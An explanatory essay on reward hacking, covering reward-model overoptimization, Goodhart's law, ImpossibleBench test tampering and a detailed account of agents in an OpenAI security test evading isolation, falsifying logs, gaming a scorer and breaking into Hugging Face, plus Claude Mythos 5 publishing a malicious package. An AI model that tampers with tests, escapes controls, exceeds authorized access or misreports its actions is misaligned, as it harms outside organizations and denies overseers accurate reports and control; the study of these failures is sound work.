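In the traffic simulation, the agent trained on the proxy did about 25 times worse than a policy that imitates human drivers. The exact ratio means little, because the cars on the ramp accumulate delay for as long as the simulation runs. But the result confirms that the agent learns to block the ramp and that a much better policy is possible in the same simulator.

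The study by Laidlaw and colleagues does not confirm the effect of capability, because it used only one size of network in each environment. They also adjusted the training settings to ensure that reward hacking occurred, since they wanted to test ways of preventing it. The claim that larger networks do worse in these environments therefore rests mainly on the original study.

### From small simulations to larger systems

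The agents in these simulations were tiny compared with current language models, and each had no information beyond its own task. A modern language model has learned that people dislike being stuck in traffic, which the traffic agent could not have known. That knowledge may help if the model's training has also taught it to care about what people want. The hand-written rewards were also unusually simple, and an engineer who watched the traffic simulation for a minute would see the parked car and change the proxy.

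*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes an attempt to automate that kind of repair in the same environments. The method trains an agent on the flawed proxy, compares its behavior with a reference policy's, and collects judgments about which is better. It then learns a correction, mainly by lowering the reward for behavior the proxy overrated, and repeats the process.

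Training agents for longer on the repaired rewards maintained or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic environments but eventually worsened it in the insulin environment, so a repair that works for one amount of training can fail with more. The judgments also came from the true reward, with some random noise added, rather than from people. Human judges would have to recognize the bad behaviour themselves, which is easy with a parked car but harder with a subtle change in insulin doses.

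Evidence from language models is mixed on whether greater capability makes reward hacking worse. *SpecBench* (2026) found less reward hacking in stronger coding models, though none were free of it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that it grew at a similar rate during training in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, even though the larger models gave better answers.

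## Reward models: how stronger optimization of a proxy lowers real quality

The rewards in those simulations were short formulas that researchers wrote by hand. No short formula can tell whether a chatbot's answer is good, so developers usually train another neural network, called a reward model, to judge it. People read pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one of each pair. The reward model gives every answer a score, and training adjusts its weights until the scores predict those choices. In the usual version, if two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 is

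$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means that answer 1 should win about 88 percent of the time.

A reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has time to read, but its scores only estimate what people would prefer, based on a limited number of human comparisons. Developers who train a language model to get high scores are therefore optimizing a proxy, even if everyone who compared the answers was careful and honest.

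### Goodhart's law

The cleaning robot that pours its bleach down the drain is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to a 1996 book chapter by Keith Hoskin.

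A reward model can match human judgments on nearly all ordinary answers and still fail, because optimization selects unusual ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimization can concentrate on answers that the reward model consistently overrates. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A language model can exploit this by apologizing even when no apology is needed.

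Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets an enormous score from the reward model. A developer who checks the model on 1,000 random answers has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing such an answer. If the developer then generates ten answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one, a worthless answer will be chosen about once in a thousand questions. With 60,000 answers per question, a worthless answer will be chosen almost every time. Generating more answers makes the reward model's rare mistakes more likely to turn up, even though the model itself has not changed.

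### A model that stands in for people

To measure this effect with real people, researchers would have to pay them to judge a huge number of answers, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. Their "gold" reward model, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, had 6 billion parameters (weights), and they treated its scores as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Since the gold model could score any answer, the researchers could track the proxy score and the "real" quality at the same time.

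The researchers optimized against the proxies in two ways. The first was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This does not change the language model. The second was reinforcement learning, which trains the model using the proxy's scores as rewards.

They measured the amount of optimization by how far the resulting policy $\pi$ had moved from the initial one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

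$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right],$$

where $y$ is an answer drawn from the new policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and grows as the new policy favours answers that the initial one would rarely have given. Gao and colleagues used its square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as their distance. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives a $d$ of about 2.4, and choosing among 60,000 gives about 3.2.

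Real quality first rose and then fell. With quality measured relative to the initial policy, so that $R(0) = 0$, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early benefit of optimization, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

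On the best-of-$n$ curve with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, quality is 0.9 at $d = 1$, peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$, and returns to zero at $d = 10$, where the optimization has brought no benefit. Beyond that, quality is negative (−2.4 at $d = 12$), meaning the answers are worse than the original model's. In general, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance at which quality peaks and the best attainable quality.

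These numbers are only an illustration, since reaching $d = 5$ by best-of-$n$ sampling would take about 200 billion answers to each question. With a proxy of 12 million parameters, quality peaked within the range tested. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls more gently. Its formula cannot be exactly right for very small $d$, because the slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches 0.

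The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to $d$, so it gives little warning of the decline. In lectures on training with human feedback, Lambert describes the same pattern in practice, where the training reward keeps rising while the model's results on other evaluations peak and then get worse.

The curves are credible because their formulas also fit results that were not used to choose them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without training a separate reward model.

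The gold model is a less convincing part of the design. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The researchers note that single questions are noisy, and the curves describe averages, but a person would have preferred the sponge. The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not any further gap between the gold model and what people want.

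### Why quality falls and does not just level off

Random error in the scores isn't enough to explain the decline. Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise, that both follow a normal distribution, and that both average zero. Then the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

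If the noise varies as much as the quality does, only half of any gain in score reflects better quality. Quality would still rise with the score, but half as fast. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a term from a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learns to score length highly. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the training data, and the extra length makes them worse. In other experiments, the researchers had seen policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

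### Stronger optimization and greater capability

Best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has the same knowledge, capability and goals when it writes the 60,000th answer as when it wrote the first. If the final answer is bad, the fault lies in the procedure that selected it. Stronger optimization can therefore do harm without making the model more capable. In reinforcement learning, the effects of optimization and capability are harder to separate, because longer training may also teach the model new skills.

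Gao and colleagues tested capability separately by comparing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, so the larger one did not find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The gap between the proxy score and the gold score was also nearly the same. These results count against a general rule that more capable models exploit a flawed proxy more. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, larger networks found a harmful strategy that smaller ones had missed.

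The study tested only two sizes, though, and none of these models was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could do so.

Larger reward models, however, clearly helped. With the policy held at 1.2 billion parameters, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so quality peaked later and higher. More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Greater size might make a policy more dangerous, but it also makes a reward model harder to exploit, so the risk depends on how the two grow relative to each other.

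More recent work complicates both results. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. A separate judge with 32 billion parameters served as the gold model. With judges that gave an immediate verdict, larger policies earned higher gold ratings. With judges that reasoned in writing first, the largest policy, at 8 billion parameters, reached the highest gold rating but began to decline earliest, after about training step 130, compared with step 320 for a policy half its size. It may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, but the study did not establish the cause. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found mixed effects of policy size, and notes that comparing two sizes cannot rule out a threshold above which exploitation jumps.

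Raychev and colleagues confirmed that larger judges tend to train better policies, even when the judge is already larger than the policy. But more accurate judges did not always produce better policies. Judges that reasoned before judging agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, yet they produced lower-rated policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one case, training against a judge that was 79.2 percent accurate produced a better policy than training against a later version of the same judge that was 82.3 percent accurate. This fits the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, since a judge's accuracy on ordinary stories is a poor guide to its accuracy on the unusual ones that optimization produces.

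High gold ratings did not guarantee good writing either. In one setting, when a policy's gold ratings peaked, 94 percent of its stories opened with the same line. When another large model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it picked the story from training with immediate verdicts in 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give.

### A proxy that leaves something out

A proxy can also fail because it ignores something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a simple mathematical model to prove how bad the results can be.

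In this model, $L$ features describe the state of the world, such as a video site's advertising revenue, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its users. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and people always prefer more of any feature if the others stay the same. But raising any feature uses up limited resources. A robot changes the world to increase a proxy that depends on only some of the features, and eventually raises the proxy as high as it can go.

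Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy counts. The proxy would then go up, so the world could not yet have settled. The robot lowers omitted features only because they use resources that could go to something the proxy counts.

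This need not make people worse off overall, since they also value the features that the robot is increasing. A simplified version of the video site shows how the harm arises. Let $A$ be advertising revenue and $W$ the well-being of users, with $A + W \le 10$, and suppose that the true value to people is

$$U = 4\sqrt{A} + W.$$

The square root means that each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the one before. The site starts with $A = 0$ and $W = 10$, and the robot maximizes $A$ alone.

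| Revenue $A$ | Well-being $W$ | True value $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 16 | −6 | 10 |
| 100 | −90 | −50 |
| 10,000 | −9,990 | −9,590 |

The early trades are good, which is why the proxy seems to work. After $A = 4$, each additional unit of revenue is worth less than the well-being lost to gain it, but the robot's objective does not include well-being, so it keeps trading until well-being can fall no further.

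The second theorem states this generally. It assumes that for any level of value $u$, the states that are both feasible and worth at least $u$ form a compact set, meaning it is bounded and includes its edges. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or bad, often because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every proxy that omits something and every level $u$, however low, the outcome will eventually be no better than $u$ provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. In this sense the loss has no limit, although in any particular world it is limited by how low the omitted features can go.

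In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because a high enough floor can keep the result from being harmful. In his example, two features $x$ and $y$ are equally valuable, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximizing $x$ alone gives a total value of about 4.25, which is a loss if the world starts with three units of each feature but a small gain if it starts with two of each. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can do harm in those cases too.

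Neth proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. If the condition holds, optimizing the proxy to the end will leave people worse off than they started. Suppose a university department rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. The condition holds if publishing only papers with no significance would make the department worse than it is now, however many it published. This condition is easier to check against a real case than compactness, but like the original theorems, it concerns the long run and doesn't show when the harm will begin.

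### When a proxy is safe to optimize

A proxy does no harm in the end if the state that maximizes it is also the best one for people. In another of Neth's examples, resources limit $x + y$ to 5, and a unit of $y$ is worth twice as much to people as a unit of $x$. A robot that maximizes $y$ and ignores $x$ will put all the resources into $y$, which is what people would want.

A proxy is also safe if the robot doesn't change the features the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain. But it is hard to build a robot that protects features nobody has listed.

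A reward model can give an answer an exceptional score because the answer is extremely good or because the score contains an extremely large error. According to results summarized in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization remains useful if the goal has heavier tails than the error, meaning that extreme quality is more common than extreme error. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimization first stops helping and then does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally defines these cases. In the worst one, the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the required proxy score rises.

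Developers cannot easily tell which case they are in, because extreme errors are too rare to show up in ordinary tests. As a precaution, they can lower an answer's score when the reward model's estimate is highly uncertain. This works only if the uncertainty is high for the answers the model scores wrongly.

Developers can also limit the optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, the largest possible gain in quality is roughly

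$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, further optimization has no more information about people's preferences to draw on, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The safe limit therefore grows very slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 6.

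Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best quality attained closely followed the predicted dependence on $M$, although they selected or reweighted the answers of a fixed model rather than training one. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same amount of optimization, so a limit that suits one method may not suit another. They also found that penalizing KL divergence during training worked much like stopping early and did not improve the quality attainable at a given KL divergence.

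Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a much gloomier conclusion about very capable agents. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy that scores outcomes, not actions. They prove that the agent can avoid catastrophe, defined as a result below a chosen safety threshold, only if the proxy contains a minimum amount of information about people's preferences. That minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers would have to list before one was attainable. If each outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the list needs about a million entries.

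One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent acting at random would rarely get a change accepted. A highly capable agent rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

The theorem relies on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In reality, someone who objects to one blackout will object to most blackouts. Marklund and colleagues argue that the required information remains enormous even when outcomes fall into groups of equal value, but they assume that a whole group is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. If one group contained every future in which the lights stay on, a capable agent could nearly always reach it, and the theorem would require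 much less information. So the result is better evidence that a safe fixed proxy could be very hard to specify than that it must be.

They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can supply, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimization does better than an agent that knows nothing. The theorem proves only that such a combination exists, so the designers still have to find it.

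The remaining option is to keep changing the proxy by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, should add $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. Going from four stages to eight would then add only as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the proxy always counts the features that matter most at the time, the robot wastes no resources, and the world does not change faster than people can respond.

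Neth replies that people who could measure every feature and its importance would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a less demanding rule: people stop the optimization whenever things start getting worse, then look for a better proxy. This requires only that they can tell whether things are improving and that the system lets them switch it off. The grid agent would defeat this rule by altering the simulator, because its operators would see nothing wrong until the blackout.

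## Language models that cheat on tests, and the attack on Hugging Face

The agent that alters a power grid's simulator is hypothetical, but current language models tamper with the tests that check their work. A programming task usually comes with unit tests, short programs that run the model's code and compare its results with the expected ones. Passing the tests is a proxy for working code, and models sometimes find ways to pass with code that doesn't work.

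### Tasks that no honest program can pass

When a model passes a test, it can be hard to tell whether it solved the problem or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by altering the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed must have cheated.

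GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76 percent of the tasks in a set that involved repairing large programs, but on 2.9 percent in a set of short, self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests, against their instructions. Others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it.

On the short problems, when the two versions of a test contradicted each other, a stricter prompt, which told GPT-5 to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, reduced its cheating from 92 percent to 1 percent. On the large programs, a similar change only reduced its rate from 66 to 54 percent. Giving GPT-5 a way to end the task and ask for human help reduced the rate further, from 54 to 9 percent, but this made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

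Some of the cheating under looser prompts could have come from misunderstanding what the user wanted, since one of those prompts also asked the model to pass all the tests. Clearer instructions should prevent such misunderstandings, and they nearly eliminated cheating on the short problems. But the model still cheated on more than half of the large programs after being told to stop, which a misunderstanding doesn't explain well.

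In other tests, asking a model not to cheat hardly helped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, reproduces results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. A model cheated in 80 percent of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was the same when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95 percent when the prompt included a request to use methods the task's designer had probably intended. No wording in the review's table reduced the rate below 70 percent.

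### Do stronger models cheat more?

In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero found mixed results elsewhere too. A report by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that stronger models usually cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. SpecBench found that stronger models cheat less. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

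These studies compare models that differ in training as well as capability, and a company can train a model to cheat less while making it more capable. Task difficulty also matters. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. A more capable model can solve more of a fixed test honestly, so its cheating rate may fall even if it is just as likely to cheat when it gets stuck. ImpossibleBench avoids this problem because no model can solve its tasks honestly.

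Rogero is more confident that more capable systems cheat in more sophisticated ways. Early game-playing agents stumbled on tricks, such as driving a boat in circles to collect points without finishing the race. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers online. It found and decoded the answers in two runs and failed in sixteen others.

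METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 covered models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by inventing results or trying to cover their tracks. This count doesn't show how often agents do such things, since it leaves out the tasks that went well. Rogero says that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

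There is also evidence that newer models misbehave less. OpenAI tested its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, for workplace errors such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely. Astra produced unintended outcomes 89 percent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this only measures how often something goes wrong. Rarer errors can still do more total harm if each one is more serious, as with the coding agent whose owner trusted it with live data. Anthropic had already concluded that Claude Mythos Preview posed a higher risk than earlier models even though it took fewer misaligned actions.

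A study of cheating has to measure both how often a model cheats and how much damage a successful cheat can do. In ImpossibleBench, the worst outcome of cheating was a faulty program that appeared to pass its tests. Two months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR was documenting agents that broke out of their test environments.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran with fewer safeguards than its public products. The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves the attack worked.

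Some of these tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't provide a way to reach the flag. The benchmark's creators didn't intend this, but they estimate that it is true of about 30 to 40 percent of the programs, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

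OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep most of them isolated from one another. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help on an improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had got around the controls meant to isolate them, and some also falsified small parts of the records of their actions.

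Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended weakness. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to make their answers seem legitimate.

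On 10 July, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next day, agents broke into its servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 percent of them took part. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

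The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also gained credentials to the company's messaging platform. Between 13 and 19 July, agents went on to take control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that its customers' data was unaffected and that the agents' actions did not raise their test scores.

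### What the agents were trying to do

Early reports assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR used a language model to classify the motives stated in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had more than one.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
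|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever they might find | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The classifier judged that the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and that solutions or earlier attempts were the main reason for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts may overlap, because an agent could study a record of someone else's attempt either to copy the solution or to learn how the scorer had judged it.

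The agents' reasoning also shows that many knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR examined 10 to 30 transcripts for this question and found no agent that had concluded the hacking was an intended part of the task. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have thought they were cheating.

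A few agents refused. METR describes one that recognized another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay out of the attack. OpenAI also found agents that "walked away", including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Others objected to particular tactics. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first dropped it.

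But none of the agents that refused to take part reported the attack. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

### Why this was an intent failure

If the agents had known that OpenAI checked only the flag, they would probably have submitted their answers and left Hugging Face alone, but they would still have been cheating. According to METR, the instructions clearly told them to use only the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. Their false belief about the scorer concerned how to get away with cheating, and correcting it would not have given them the intended goal.

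This makes the case clearer than the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, where the Replit agent may have lost track of the code freeze. These agents had the relevant rule in mind, so in the terms of Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, they knowingly acted against the developer's intent.

OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit particular weaknesses, but the agents were pursuing a passing score, which was only a proxy for that. A faked success would have given OpenAI a wrong answer. So although the agents worked persistently on something connected to their assignment, and there is no sign that they set out to harm Hugging Face, they were not just trying too hard to do what OpenAI had asked.

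Messages from other agents complicate this account. OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams, so an agent might have mistaken another agent's message for a legitimate instruction. In one case, an agent stopped before running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because the task didn't allow real harm to an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. Confusion about who was in charge may explain why that agent changed its mind, but it doesn't explain why the group was already attacking Hugging Face.

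OpenAI's investigation suggests that training produced both the cheating and the teamwork. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, which training then reinforced. That is a failure of outer alignment, because the reward favoured something OpenAI did not want. Unauthorized communication also became more common during the run. OpenAI believes it began when models trained to cooperate using approved tools carried that cooperation over to situations where they were supposed to work alone. This looks more like goal misgeneralization, although later rewards for successful cheating may have strengthened it.

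### What numbers and cooperation added

An agent with the same goal but less skill might have edited a test file, as some models did in ImpossibleBench, or given up. These agents could find previously unknown flaws in real systems, and OpenAI had given some of them enough computing time to keep working for days. The agents that used the most reasoning effort were responsible for most of the incident.

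Their numbers mattered too. Suppose each agent has a probability $p$ of finding a way into a system, and $N$ agents search independently. The probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, a single agent will almost certainly fail, but there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of 1,200 agents will succeed. Without communication, an average of 1.2 agents would get in. If a successful agent shares its method with all the others, the average rises to about 840.

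Having more agents also makes it less likely that all of them will behave well. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 99 percent chance of refusing to start an attack, the chance that all of them would refuse would be about 1 in 170,000. Real agents are not independent, because many are copies of the same model and they can influence one another. Still, testing one agent alone may reveal little about what a large group will do. The agent that stayed out of the attack could not stop it just by refusing.

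METR concluded that by cooperating, the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. An agent whose time was running out passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated the work of hundreds of others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own task but would give the group information about the scorer. An agent working alone would have had no reason to do this, since its run would end before it could use the result.

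However, the agents were far from perfectly coordinated. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none of them answered. METR could not determine how much the coordination helped overall, and it saw no sign that, by 13 July, the agents had found a general way to fool the scorer.

### The limits of the investigation and the aftermath

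Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and could question OpenAI's staff. METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted about \$400,000 in free computing credits to carry it out. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says no undisclosed removals were important to its conclusions.

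OpenAI limited the investigation mainly to the week of the attack. The investigation didn't cover the earlier misbehaviour in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run new experiments on the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. They therefore couldn't run the most direct test of what the agents were trying to do, which would be to put the same model in the same position, tell it how the scorer worked, and see what it did.

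The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. A smaller number of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that the model made errors and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. Their main findings are more reliable than the exact counts because the messages and the damage at Hugging Face also support those findings. OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents, so outsiders have to rely on METR's description (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

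OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier warning signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand why this mattered. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack.

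After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and extended its monitoring to more of its internal tests. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. ImpossibleBench found that giving models a way out of a task greatly reduced cheating by some of them. In a new test based on ExploitGym, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This protection is useful, but if the behaviour returns when developers remove those instructions, training has not removed the underlying tendency.

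The next model, GPT-6 Astra, did better on workplace tasks, but Transformer reports that it went far outside its assigned task in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Astra wrote malicious code for an outside software project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers, sometimes even when its instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. The whole project was a simulation, and the institute noted that Astra often considered this possibility, so it might have behaved differently with real people. Such suspicions make it harder to tell what a model is trying to do, including in a case where Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real system.

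## Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious software package: false belief or wrong motive

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that they were going beyond their task. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, wrote that everything around it was simulated while it broke into a real company's database during a security exercise. If it honestly believed this, the harm came from a mistake, but if it held the belief because the belief let it carry on, the case looks more like an intent failure. Anthropic leaned towards the mistake explanation in July 2026 and towards intent failure in September.

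### Exercises that were supposed to be offline

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside organizations' systems, and a fourth in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

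All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside company, Irregular. As in ExploitGym, the model had to retrieve a hidden flag, this time by breaking into a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking, since the purpose was to measure what they could do.

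Mythos 5 was assigned to hack a fictional company. It found a document with instructions for the company's staff to install a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. In a sealed simulation, this might have been a legitimate solution, and Anthropic thinks the exercise's designers may have intended it.

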